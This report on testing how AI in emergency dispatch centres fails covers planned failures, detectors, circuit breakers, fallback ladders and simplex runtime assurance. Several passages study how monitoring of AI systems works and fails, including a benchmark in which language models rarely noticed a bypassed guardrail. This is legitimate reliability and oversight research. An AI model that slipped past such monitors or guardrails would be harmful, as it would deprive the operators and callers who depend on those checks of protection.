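# Testing how AI systems in critical services fail, by planned failures and fallback drills

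## What graceful degradation is and what a planned failure tests

Graceful degradation is a system's ability to keep its essential service running safely when a part fails, even if it loses some speed, quality or range. Engineers designed for it long before AI. A hospital that loses mains power, for example, uses a generator to run its operating theatres but not its canteen. A planned failure tests whether such a design works. The operators deliberately cause a fault or an outage, at a chosen time and within set limits, and watch how the service responds. Hospitals do this when they cut the mains supply to see whether the generator starts.

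Emergency dispatch, power grids and hospitals now give parts of their work to AI, and they have to keep running when the AI stops or gives wrong answers. A design document is poor evidence that they can, because the backup may depend on the same network as the main system, and staff who have not worked without the AI for a year may be slow at it. Deliberately making the AI fail under controlled conditions is the most direct way to find out, though it carries risks when real callers are involved.

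### A dispatch centre with AI call triage

The running example is an emergency dispatch centre, known in the United States as a 911 centre. Call-takers answer the phones, and dispatchers send police, ambulances or fire engines. Both use a computer-aided dispatch system, the software that holds the list of open incidents. AI answers or sorts some calls (the trade calls this triage), transcribes what callers say and suggests which calls should come first. The centre is fictional, but real centres already use AI for each of these jobs.

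*How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists several examples of AI in emergency call centers. Nashville has transcribed calls in real time since June 2024. Charleston County, South Carolina, uses an AI call-taker on its administrative lines, and in Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant processes up to 40% of administrative-line calls. In Monterey County, California, AI received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, according to the county's 911 director in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The San Diego sheriff's system can also reorder the non-emergency queue. For example, it might move a caller whose car was broken into ahead of people asking who is in jail, according to GovTech.

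Estimates of how many 911 centres use AI depend on what a survey counts. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December 2026 that 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI; the 740 respondents thought it should start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation. Intrado (2026), a vendor of 911 systems, claimed that nearly half of 911 professionals already use it. Yet only 4% of centres had automated tools for screening calls in 2025, according to EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout*. A year of growth may explain some of that gap, but most of it is probably because "AI" also covers noise reduction and live captions. The 4% figure matters more for studying failure, because losing call-screening software leaves callers waiting in a queue, while losing captions is an inconvenience.

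New Orleans is the best-documented case of AI on an emergency line. Karl Fasold, who directs the Orleans Parish Communication District, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash brings 20 or more calls. Calls are answered in order, so someone calling about a heart attack waits behind all of them. Since autumn 2023, the district has used a tool from Carbyne, a maker of call-handling software, to take some of the crash calls.

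OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) says the tool takes a call only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that has already been reported. An artificial voice asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. The voice tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash. They can then hang up, or stay on the line if they were involved or have something to add.

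The district published this to rebut a newspaper story. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), in the Shreveport Times, gave readers the impression that software was replacing people, and national outlets repeated it. The newspaper's parent company changed the headline and text on 10 August 2026, and the newspaper apologised a day later (OPCD, *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911*, 2026). The corrected article, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), follows the district's description.

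Even after the correction, the sources disagree about when the AI answers calls. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprint from the Times-Picayune, reports that every caller within 200 metres of a live crash goes straight to the AI, whether or not an operator is free. The district says the AI steps in when all call-takers are busy. That is more likely right, because Fasold told NTIA the same thing in 2024, two years before the dispute. The difference matters for planning a test because, if the AI runs only when nobody is free, the people who must take over when it fails will always be busy already.

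The district has not publicly explained what happens at that moment. Fasold said in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that a call goes to a human by default if it does not fit the narrow use the tool was built for. That explains how a working tool handles an unusual call, but not what the phone system does with a caller when the tool has stopped working or is using an out-of-date list of crashes.

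The AI tool answered the first two 911 calls about the Bourbon Street terrorist attack before passing them to a human, Fasold told the Times-Picayune, and for roughly 20 seconds the centre had the attack recorded as a hit-and-run. The handover worked quickly, but this account doesn't fit well with the published rule, under which the first call about a new event should go to a person because no crash has been reported nearby. An officer's radio message may have already opened a crash record, or there may have been an earlier accident close by. Replaying those two calls against a copy of the system would be a good first test.

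### How often dispatch technology fails

Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 911 Report* (2025) put the share of 911 centres that had a technology outage in the past year at 88%, up from 75% in 2024. People in the field quote this figure more than any other. It comes from a survey that Carbyne ran with NENA, the professional association for 911, which received 1,379 responses from public safety professionals.

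The 88% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Carbyne's survey page, *From Pressure to Progress*, gives it as a share of respondents, not centres, and a large centre with one bad night could supply many respondents. Respondents were also self-selected, since NENA's *Share Your Insights in the Third-Annual Pulse of 9-1-1 Survey* was an open invitation with a $10 gift card. Carbyne sells the cloud systems it recommends as the solution. The figure covers any technology outage, so it gives no rate for AI tools in particular.

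Carbyne's page still carried the 2025 edition in September 2026. Other vendors report similar figures. Intrado's *2026 State of the 9-1-1 Industry Report* (2026) puts the share of centres that had an outage in the last year at 90%, but the company's summary doesn't describe the sample. In the *New 2025 U.S. Public Safety Trends Report* (2025) from Mark43, which sells dispatch software, 95% of public safety professionals cited at least one outage or malfunction. The safe conclusion is that an outage in any given year is normal for a dispatch centre and that nobody has measured the rate well.

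Public safety agencies seem less prepared for major disruptions than for routine work. Police1's *Survey finds public safety agencies face readiness gaps* reported on a survey of 915 police, fire, ambulance and corrections staff, most of them in command roles. While 78% said their agencies were prepared for typical calls, 22% said they were prepared for major operational disruptions. The sample was not specific to dispatch, and people's ratings of their own readiness are weak evidence, which is a reason to test it.

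### Faults, failures and why a dispatch centre cannot stop

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in one part of a system, such as a crashed server or a speech model that mishears an accent. A failure occurs when the service no longer delivers what it should. Most of the engineering goes into keeping faults from becoming failures.

The New Orleans tool gets its list of live crashes from the dispatch system. Suppose a similar feed freezes in the example centre. This is the fault. An hour later, the AI is asking callers about a crash that the police have long since cleared. Most of them say no and reach a person after losing a few seconds. Then someone calls about a new and worse crash on the same corner, says yes, and hangs up. The centre has now failed, and this is a silent failure because the AI kept answering calls normally and no alarm sounded. Carbyne advertises 99.999% uptime for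 its call handling, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but a failure like this would not lower that figure.

Requiring human approval for an AI system's actions is a common reassurance, but it does not help the caller in this example who hung up, because no human ever heard the call. Intrado states that no AI system has the authority to dispatch help or close an incident without explicit human authorisation. That rule guards against software sending an ambulance to the wrong place.

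Engineers distinguish two ways for a system to behave when a fault gets through. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state. For example, a railway signal that loses power shows red, and the trains wait. A fail-operational system keeps working, as an aircraft's flight controls must, because there is no harmless way to stop in mid-air. Dispatch must also keep working. As one respondent to the Pulse survey said, "There is no pause button in 911." If the centre stops, people go on having heart attacks, and an unanswered call causes harm whether or not anybody records it.

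OPCD also runs the city's 311 line for non-emergency questions and is preparing an AI agent for it. That line doesn't need to degrade gracefully. In Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), Fasold reasoned that on 311, "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas on 911 someone could die. An information line can be fail-safe, playing a recorded apology and closing when something goes wrong.

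An AI tool inside a 911 centre can be fail-safe too, but only if calls go to something that works when the tool is switched off. In New Orleans they go to a queue answered by people. San Diego has the same arrangement for calls the AI cannot place, according to Police1, and so does the centre in *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, where callers can opt out of the automated process at several points. Whether switching the tool off is harmless then depends on how much work reaches the queue at once. Monterey's 2,920 calls in a month come to about 97 a day. In New Orleans, Fasold estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, in an agency about 40% short of full staffing. Most of that work comes in the morning and evening rush, when crashes happen, so it would be harder to absorb than the same amount spread evenly through the day.

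Graceful degradation is the realistic aim here, since a centre without its AI will be slower. For translation, the loss should be mild. CISA says AI translation lets call-takers in New Orleans and elsewhere process calls 70% faster by removing the need for an outside interpreter. But Fasold told NTIA that his staff still relied on interpreters and used the AI for the critical first moments, before the interpreter joined. If the AI translator fails, those calls slow down, but staff can fall back on the interpreters they already use every day, which they couldn't do if the centre had cancelled its interpreter contract.

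"Continues safely" must be defined with a number before anyone can test it, because otherwise testers can only report their impressions. The example centre might decide that without AI it will accept longer waits on the non-emergency line and typed notes in place of transcripts, but that no emergency caller may wait more than a fixed number of seconds to reach a person.

### The chain that every planned failure tests

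Between a fault and a safe recovery lie the same five steps, whatever the service. In the example centre they run as follows.

1. Fault. The AI stops, slows down or starts giving wrong answers.
2. Detection. A monitoring program or a person notices. A crash is easy to notice, and a frozen list of accidents is not.
3. Decision to switch. Software or a supervisor decides to stop relying on the AI. This step fails when nobody is sure who has the authority, or when the supervisor waits to see whether the problem clears up.
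4. Fallback. Something else does the work: a simpler model, fixed rules, a backup system or people. It has to carry the full load at that hour of that day.
5. Return to normal. The centre brings the AI back, clears the backlog and enters whatever staff wrote on paper. Returning too early puts callers back on a system that is still faulty.

Calls keep arriving during the delays in the middle of the chain, so the number exposed to the fault is roughly the arrival rate multiplied by the total time to detect, decide and switch. New Orleans handles over a thousand emergency calls a day, or about 42 an hour. Suppose a centre of that size put every call through AI triage, which New Orleans does not. If detection took ten minutes, the decision five and the switch five, about 14 callers would reach the faulty system. Cutting the switch to one minute would spare about three of them, and cutting detection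 to two minutes would spare between five and six. More callers would be affected at rush hour.

The arithmetic also shows why testing one step alone can mislead. If a standby system can take over in a second but nobody notices for an hour that it is needed, the failure still lasts about an hour.

### Four kinds of test

A centre can test the chain in four ways, which differ in how much of the chain is real. The frozen accident list is a fair basis for comparison because someone could easily overlook that fault.

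In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, a facilitator describes the fault to supervisors and technical staff and asks who would do what. It takes an afternoon and puts no callers at risk. It is good at exposing gaps in authority and knowledge, such as a night supervisor who does not know that she may switch the AI off, or a team in which nobody has the vendor's emergency number. It cannot show whether anyone would have noticed the frozen list, because the facilitator has told them about it.

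In a simulation, call-takers sit at training desks and handle invented calls with an AI that has scripted faults. The organisers can leave a fault unannounced and count how many callers the AI asks about a crash that is no longer there before someone speaks up. They can also time staff working from paper and maps. But the script includes only the faults its writers thought of, and staff who know they are in an exercise are probably more suspicious than they would be on a real shift at four in the morning.

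Fault injection in a test environment checks how the software handles faults. Engineers run a copy of the real system, cut the feed from the dispatch software, and check whether the monitoring raises an alarm and the calls move to the human queue. They can repeat this hundreds of times with a feed that is slow, empty or gives locations one street off. The results apply to the real system only as far as the copy matches it, and they reveal little about how tired staff would perform.

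In a live AI-off drill, the centre switches off or ignores the AI and serves real callers without it. Only this test shows whether the staff on that shift can carry the real load. Because the callers are real, it is also the only test that can hurt someone, so the centre needs an abort criterion, a measured limit fixed in advance at which the drill stops. A live drill is a weaker test of the early steps, because everyone knows the AI is off and nobody has to detect a failure. Switching the AI off also simulates an outage, but not a tool that keeps running but gives wrong output.

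| Step | Discussion exercise | Simulation | Fault injection in a test environment | Live AI-off drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Described | Scripted | Real, in a copy of the system | Real, but only a switch-off |
| Detection | Not tested | Real people, imitation screens | Real monitoring software | Usually not tested |
| Decision to switch | Talked through | Real people, no real stakes | Real where software decides | Made in advance |
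| Fallback | Talked through | Real people, invented calls | Real backup software, artificial load | Real people, real calls |
| Return to normal | Talked through | Partly practised | Real software, no human backlog | Real, with the backlog |

Many centres already have a chance to run the fourth kind of test when their software is updated. In the Mark43 survey, 54% of first responders said their dispatch system was typically unavailable for more than ten hours a year because of software updates. During those hours, staff work without a tool they normally rely on, at a scheduled time. If the centre records how long callers wait and what goes wrong, it gets some of the evidence a drill would provide, although an update at a quiet hour doesn't test the centre under rush-hour load.

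## Detecting that the AI has failed

A detector that only checks whether the AI has stopped answering is simple to build. Wrong answers that arrive on time and look normal are harder to detect. A dispatch centre needs several detectors, because each misses faults that another would catch.

### No answer: heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends to a separate monitor at fixed intervals, say every ten seconds. If three in a row fail to arrive, the monitor raises an alarm. A timeout limits how long a system waits for a reply. For example, if the AI doesn't answer a call within a set number of seconds, the phone system sends the caller to a person. Together, heartbeats and timeouts catch crashes, dead network links and overloaded servers.

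They can also give false comfort, because a program can be running without doing its job. This happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, on 14 August 2003, before a blackout that cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). FirstEnergy's alarm software contained no AI, but a triage AI could stall in the same way. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

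- 14:14. The last valid alarm reached the control room. The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it.
- 14:41. The server running the alarm program failed. Its software moved automatically to a standby server, and the alarm program arrived there still stalled.
- 14:54. The standby failed too.
- 15:05. The first of three high-voltage lines touched an overgrown tree and shut down. No alarm sounded.
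- 15:08. IT staff restarted the main server. The diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms stayed frozen.
- 15:32 and 15:41. The other two lines hit trees and shut down.
- 15:42. A control-room operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working.

The failure lasted 88 minutes before the people who could repair it knew about it. The cascade that blacked out the region began about 24 minutes later. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Had they known the alarms were dead, they could have watched the grid by checking screen after screen, though slowly and with difficulty, because the rest of the system was still collecting mostly sound data throughout that time. The servers had automatically paged the IT staff, who didn't tell the control room. Some paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line, and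 the inquiry found no sign that anyone noticed.

FirstEnergy had nothing to warn it that its alarm program had failed. NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, now requires evidence of a monitor that notifies grid operators when the alarm processor fails, under its standard *TOP-010-1(i)*. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) says the monitor can run inside the main system but must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor.

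The dispatch centre's triage AI should send a heartbeat only after it has sorted a short test message. Otherwise the heartbeat shows little more than that the computer is on.

### Unusable answers and unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary software can check the format and range of an AI's answers in milliseconds. A format check rejects an answer that the next program can't use, such as a priority code that doesn't exist or an empty transcript of a two-minute call. A range check rejects values that can't be right, such as an address 300 miles outside the county.

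The same kind of check works on the data going into the AI, where it could catch the frozen accident list from the running example. NERC gives two relevant signs of bad data: a value outside its permitted range, and a reading that has not changed within a set time. The second can give a false alarm in a dispatch centre, since a quiet night may bring no new crashes for three hours. The feed should therefore carry a new time stamp every minute, even when the list stays the same. If the stamp is five minutes old, the tool stops asking callers about crashes and transfers them to a person.

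A check for unfamiliar inputs tests whether a call resembles those the developers used to train and test the AI. The software can score each call by its language, background noise and wording, and pass the least familiar ones to a person. It can also compare the AI's results over a whole hour with the usual results for that time. If the AI usually marks one call in ten as urgent on a Friday evening but tonight marks one in forty, either the calls or the AI has probably changed.

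This check measures how unusual a call is, which is only loosely related to error. An AI may handle an unusual call correctly and still make a mistake on an ordinary one. The limit for flagging a call is also hard to set, as the first calls about the Bourbon Street attack show. The New Orleans centre briefly recorded the attack as a hit-and-run, and a caller describing a vehicle that has struck people sounds much like one describing a road accident.

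### Comparison with a second method

Another way to catch the AI's mistakes is to check its answers against a second source. The centre could run a simple list of rules beside the AI, such as one that marks any call containing "not breathing" as urgent, and track how often the two disagree. It could also compare the AI's suggested priority with the one the call-taker finally entered. That comparison takes almost no extra work, but it makes the AI look more accurate than it is if busy call-takers accept its suggestions without thinking.

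The second method has to use separate data as well as separate logic. If two programs read the same accident list and it stops updating, their results will still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the fault.

Someone also has to act when the two methods disagree. In 2003, FirstEnergy could check its alarms against reports from its neighbours. At 14:32 the power company AEP rang to say that a line the two companies shared had tripped and reconnected. The task force found that the FirstEnergy operator, who had no alarm for it, dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Further warnings came from a nuclear plant, regional grid coordinators and FirstEnergy's own field staff. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) excludes "the alarm processor failed" from its list of causes and blames decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. These phone calls support that judgement,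 though it seems a little hard on operators whose screens showed nothing wrong. FirstEnergy could have adopted, at no cost, a written rule to treat the screen as suspect once two outside reports contradicted it.

### Test calls with known answers

The most direct way to check the AI's accuracy is to give it test calls for which experienced dispatchers have already agreed on the correct priority, and count its mistakes. The centre has to label these calls inside its own systems so that nobody sends an ambulance in response.

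Suppose the AI normally sorts 95% of calls correctly and slips to 85%. One wrong answer proves nothing, since one in twenty is wrong on a good day. The centre has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm when the AI is healthy, and how sure it wants to be of catching a real fall, which statisticians call power. Take 5% for the first and 90% for the second. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, gives the number of test calls as

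$$N \ge \frac{(a\,s_0 + b\,s_1)^2}{(e_1 - e_0)^2}$$

Here $e_0$ is the normal error rate (0.05) and $e_1$ is the rate to detect (0.15). Each $s$ measures how much single answers vary at that error rate and equals $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which is 0.218 at the normal rate and 0.357 at the higher one. The multipliers come from the normal distribution: $a$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and $b$ is 1.282 for 90% power. The formula gives 66.6, which rounds up to 67 calls. NIST recommends a correction to the approximation that raises this to 77. With 67 calls, the centre could sound the alarm when seven or more answers are wrong. Calculated exactly, that rule has a false-alarm rate of 5.0% and power of 89%.

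Sending 67 test calls at one a minute takes over an hour. In that time, about 47 real calls would reach a centre as busy as the one in New Orleans. If all of them went through the AI, it would missort about seven instead of the usual two.

The 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high, because it applies to each batch of 67 calls. At 21 batches a day, a healthy AI would set off about one false alarm a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Cutting the rate to 1% takes about 94 calls per batch and reduces false alarms to roughly one a week, but it delays detection of a real fall by another 27 minutes.

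The centre can partly ease this trade-off by testing faster. A test call every ten seconds would finish the batch of 67 in 11 minutes, if the AI has spare capacity and the centre has enough different recordings. Bigger failures are also detected sooner. An AI that had dropped to handling 50% of calls correctly would make its seventh mistake after about 14 calls.

Small declines are much harder to catch. By the same formula, a slip from 95% to 92% takes about 555 calls to detect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice described such declines in its own service. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced weeks of poor answers to three bugs. Starting on 5 August 2025, one bug sent 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated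 mistakes. User complaints prompted the investigation, and the company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

Anthropic's coding tool had a similar problem the following spring. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither staff use nor evaluations at first reproduced what users were describing. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop from one added instruction. A dispatch centre can rely on complaints even less, because callers can't tell when the AI has put them too far down the queue. Reports would have to come from call-takers and ambulance crews who found a patient sicker than the screen had suggested.

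### Reading the logs with another AI

Many newer AI systems are agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps by calling software tools and sometimes other agents. They leave telemetry, a record of each step with its timing, status and output. It would be convenient if another AI could diagnose failures from that record.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by injecting ten types of fault into five agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant. The faults included tools that failed or responded slowly, corrupted outputs, and requests sent to the wrong agent. The benchmark has 250 records of runs with faults and 25 of clean runs. Five language models read each record, with all traces of the injection removed, and ranked the most likely faults.

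The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. No model identified the faulty component more than 31% of the time, or both the fault type and the component more than 22% of the time. Results varied widely by fault. When a tool returned an explicit error, every model had the right fault among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 runs. No model did so in more than one of 25 runs when a guardrail was bypassed, meaning that a safety check approved a request it should have blocked. The record showed a "pass", and a reader who doesn't know the policy can't tell a wrongful pass from a proper one.

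Giving the models a clean run of the same task for comparison helped them detect some faults. For one model, it raised detection of oversized outputs by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't change detection of bypassed guardrails, and it made corrupted outputs slightly harder to spot.

These scores probably understate what a service could achieve. An operator deciding whether to switch off the AI only needs to notice that something is wrong, which is easier than naming the fault. Zhang and colleagues also left simple rules for later work. Every "infinite loop" record contained at least three identical calls, which a few lines of code could count, yet DeepSeek listed that fault in only two of 25 runs. False alarms also varied between models. DeepSeek recognised 22 of the 25 clean runs as clean, while the smallest model recognised one. For now, a centre would do better to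 use rules for faults that are obvious in the records and known-answer calls for the rest.

### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a small program that sits in front of the AI and cuts it off when it fails too often, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current. Microsoft's *Circuit breaker* gives the standard description of its three states.

- Closed. Calls go to the AI as usual, and the breaker counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens.
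- Open. No calls reach the AI. In the example centre they go straight to the backup, and a timer starts.
- Half-open. When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed it closes again, and if they fail it reopens.

In one of Microsoft's programming libraries, the breaker stops requests for five seconds by default, which may suit a shopping website. A dispatch centre would want minutes, and its trial requests should be test calls, so that no real call is lost if the AI has not recovered. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that administrators be able to overrule the breaker by forcing it open or closed.

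The threshold involves the same trade-off as the batch of test calls. Suppose a healthy AI times out on one call in a hundred and the centre takes a thousand calls a day. A breaker that opened at the first timeout would open needlessly about ten times a day. One that waited for three timeouts in a row would do so about once in three years, provided the timeouts are unrelated. But in a real outage, at 42 calls an hour, three callers would reach the failed system over about four minutes before the breaker opened. A heartbeat every ten seconds detects the same outage in half a minute and doesn't depend on callers reaching the failed system.

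A breaker acts only on what its programmers defined as a failure, which by default usually means errors and timeouts. A breaker in front of the New Orleans tool would therefore stay closed while the tool asked about a crash that the police had cleared an hour before. To catch such failures, the centre also has to send the breaker the results of the other detectors.

A backup can fail to start even when a detector has caught the fault. In April 2014, a coding error at a call-routing facility in Colorado left seven states without some or all of their 911 service for up to six hours, and more than 6,600 calls never reached a call centre, according to APCO, an association of public safety communications officials. The monitoring software detected a problem but classed it as "low level". Staff at Intrado, which ran the facility, were already dealing with alarms from another outage and didn't realise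 how serious this one was. IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying* reports that the low rating also prevented calls from being automatically rerouted to Miami. Intrado's staff seem to have learned how serious the outage was only because the phone company CenturyLink called them.

### Triggers and the authority to switch off

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, for taking the AI out of use or limiting it to giving advice. A 2026 proposal on human fallback in chemical plants sorts triggers into three kinds, all of which also apply to dispatch.

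AI-health triggers are signs of a problem with the AI itself, such as lost or corrupted inputs or unstable behaviour. In a plant, the trigger might be a temperature that starts to swing up and down because of the AI's adjustments. In the dispatch centre, it would be an out-of-date accident list or a seventh wrong answer.

Safety triggers are based on the state of the service, whatever the AI appears to be doing. In a plant, for example, the trigger could be pressure nearing the level at which the emergency shutdown system would act. In the dispatch centre, it could be an emergency caller waiting longer than the agreed limit. The centre doesn't need to know why the wait has grown before it stops relying on the AI. These triggers can catch a fault that every AI-health check has missed, but only after callers have begun to be affected.

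Human judgement can catch failures that nobody thought to measure. For example, a call-taker may notice that three callers in a row have denied knowing about the crash the AI keeps mentioning, or the security team may suspect an intruder. Such signs are worth including even though they are vague. At FirstEnergy, it was a person who eventually reported that the alarms had stopped working.

All three depend on somebody having the authority to act. The plant proposal would let the operator at the console switch the AI off as soon as a written trigger occurs, without waiting for a distant AI team. The shift supervisor would then decide how long it stays off. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. In the dispatch centre, the same rule would let any call-taker take the AI off the line when a written trigger occurs, and the supervisor would decide when it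 comes back.

One objection to letting call-takers switch off the AI is that a nervous call-taker could switch off a working AI at rush hour and overload the queue for human call-takers, which could do real harm in a short-staffed centre. This is a good reason to let call-takers remove the AI from one line or one type of call first, but a much weaker reason to make them ring the vendor for permission.

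Late detection also makes it harder to decide how to respond. When FirstEnergy's IT staff learned about the alarms, they discussed a full restart of the system with the operators. The task force reported that they decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and they would have had even fewer tools during the restart. Later that day, the company established with the software's maker that a restart was the only remedy. It would have been much less dangerous an hour before that discussion, when the first of the three lines had not yet failed.

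### Testing the detectors

If a detector has never raised an alarm, the system may be healthy or the detector may be broken. Operators can test the detector by injecting a fault it should catch, preferably in a copy of the system. The limits below are examples for the dispatch centre.

| Detector | Fault to inject | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Freeze the AI program without shutting it down | Alarm within 30 seconds |
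| Timeout | Delay every reply by 15 seconds | Caller reaches a person at the set limit |
| Format and range checks | Return an address in another state; stop the accident list's time stamp | Software rejects the address and marks the list as stale |
| Unfamiliar-input check | Play calls in a language absent from the training data | Those calls go to a person, and ordinary calls do not |
| Second method | Lower the priority on one in ten of the AI's answers | Disagreements pass the limit |
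| Known-answer calls | Replace about one in ten correct answers with wrong ones | Seventh error within 67 calls, in about nine runs out of ten |
| Circuit breaker | Make the AI fail repeatedly, then recover | Breaker opens, and closes only after the trial calls succeed |

The heartbeat test uses a freeze rather than a shutdown because a shutdown is too easy to detect. FirstEnergy's servers paged the IT staff when they crashed, but nothing alerted the staff when the alarm program stalled.

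The testers should repeat the known-answer test. A detector with 89% power will miss a real fall about one time in nine even when it is working properly, so a single miss is weak evidence of a defect. Twenty runs should produce about 18 alarms. If they produce ten, something is wrong with the detector or the test calls. The testers should also do twenty runs with no fault to count the false alarms.

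Testers must also check that the injected fault took effect. Zhang and colleagues compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and looked for the change the fault should have caused. Adding 15 seconds to a tool's reply lengthened that step by 15 seconds in the typical run. The same delay in a message between agents changed the total time by between -3 and +26 seconds, because the other agent's working time varied so much. In some of those runs the delay barely showed, so a tester who saw no alarm could easily have blamed the detector by mistake.

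Finally, each test should check that the alarm reaches a person who can act on it. In 2014 the monitoring software registered the fault with the wrong severity rating, and the rerouting of 911 calls to Miami never started. A test that checked only whether the software registered the fault would have passed, whereas requiring a supervisor in the call management centre to report that 911 calls were failing would have exposed both problems.

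## Automatic backups and how they take control

When a detector finds a fault, something else has to take over the work. The fastest replacement is usually other software, because it can start within seconds and doesn't need an available staff member. It is hard to choose a replacement that the same fault won't disable, and to switch to it while it can still handle the work.

### The ladder of fallbacks

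Engineers often arrange fallbacks in order, from the closest substitute for the AI down to a safe stop. The example dispatch centre could have five levels.

| Fallback | What the centre loses | What it still shares with the AI it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, running elsewhere | Very little, perhaps the calls in progress | The model's mistakes, the accident list, the phone network |
| Another provider's model | Instructions and limits tuned to the first model | The accident list, the centre's own software, perhaps the same cloud host |
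| Older or weaker model | Accuracy, perhaps some languages | The accident list, often the provider and the training data |
| Fixed rules | Any understanding of free speech | The accident list, and the AI's transcripts if the rules read them |
| Safe stop | All automatic triage | The phone network and the staff |

Switching to the same model running elsewhere is the only true failover on this ladder, because only then is the standby equivalent to the system it replaces. It protects against a failed server or a data centre outage. Amazon, for instance, gives each zone of its cloud separate power and networks, and avoids installing a software change in several zones at once. But the copy will make the same mistakes as the original, such as putting heart attacks too low in the queue.

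Another provider's model should make different mistakes, though the two models may share more of them than the centre hopes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, warns that duplicated AI components can share design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap. The centre can measure the overlap with its known-answer calls. If each model missorts 5% of calls and their mistakes are unrelated, both will missort the same call about 2.5 times in a thousand. If they do so 20 times in a thousand, the second model has much the same weaknesses as the first.

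A weaker model can run on a computer inside the centre and keep working when the internet connection fails. Fixed rules are even less likely to fail, but only if they don't depend on the AI's output. A rule that searches a transcript for "not breathing" stops working when the AI that writes the transcripts stops. A recorded message that tells callers to press 1 if they are ringing about the crash on Canal Street needs no transcript, though it needs an up-to-date accident list.

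A safe stop can itself have stages. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues describe one they built for a small rover that a neural network steers down a corridor. As the rover nears an obstacle, a simpler program limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. A person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. In the dispatch centre, the last stage sends every call to people.

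Trying each backup in order would waste callers' time. If the phone system waits five seconds for each of three models, the caller hears 15 seconds of silence before the keypad menu starts. It is better to choose the backup according to the fault. If a server is dead, the system should switch to the same model elsewhere. If a model gives a run of wrong answers, a different model or people should take over. If the accident list is out of date, the system should avoid every backup that reads it, including the keypad menu.

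### A simple controller that guards a complex one

The ladder doesn't explain how to rely on an AI that nobody can prove safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed an answer in 2001 under the name "using simplicity to control complexity". He illustrated it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) with two programs that sort a list. Engineers can prove that the slow program always works, but they can't prove this for the faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program if a checker stops it from adding, changing or deleting items and confirms that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

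This works because checking a sorted list is easy. But for a machine that moves, there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution was to check the state the command would lead to. An unproven command is safe to carry out if the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Engineers call this a simplex architecture, and use "runtime assurance" for the wider practice of supervising an unverified system while it runs. It works in five steps.

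1. Before the system goes into service, engineers verify the simple controller and calculate the region of states from which it can always recover.
2. In operation, the AI proposes a command.
3. A monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
4. If that state lies inside the region, the command goes through. If it doesn't, the simple controller takes over.
5. The AI gets control back only when the system is well inside the region, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

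Let $x_t$ be the state now, $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ the state the monitor predicts for the next step if the AI's command goes through, and $R$ the recoverable region. The AI keeps control as long as

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} \in R$$

and regains it only when $x_t \in S$, where $S$ is a smaller region inside $R$. Nesti and colleagues also tried the design on a pendulum that a motor balances upright. Its state consists of two angles and their speeds, and they defined the regions as

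$$R = \{x : x^{\top}Px < 1\}, \qquad S = \{x : x^{\top}Px < 0.1\}$$

Here $P$ is a table of weights that combines the four measurements into a single number, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller is sure to rebalance it.

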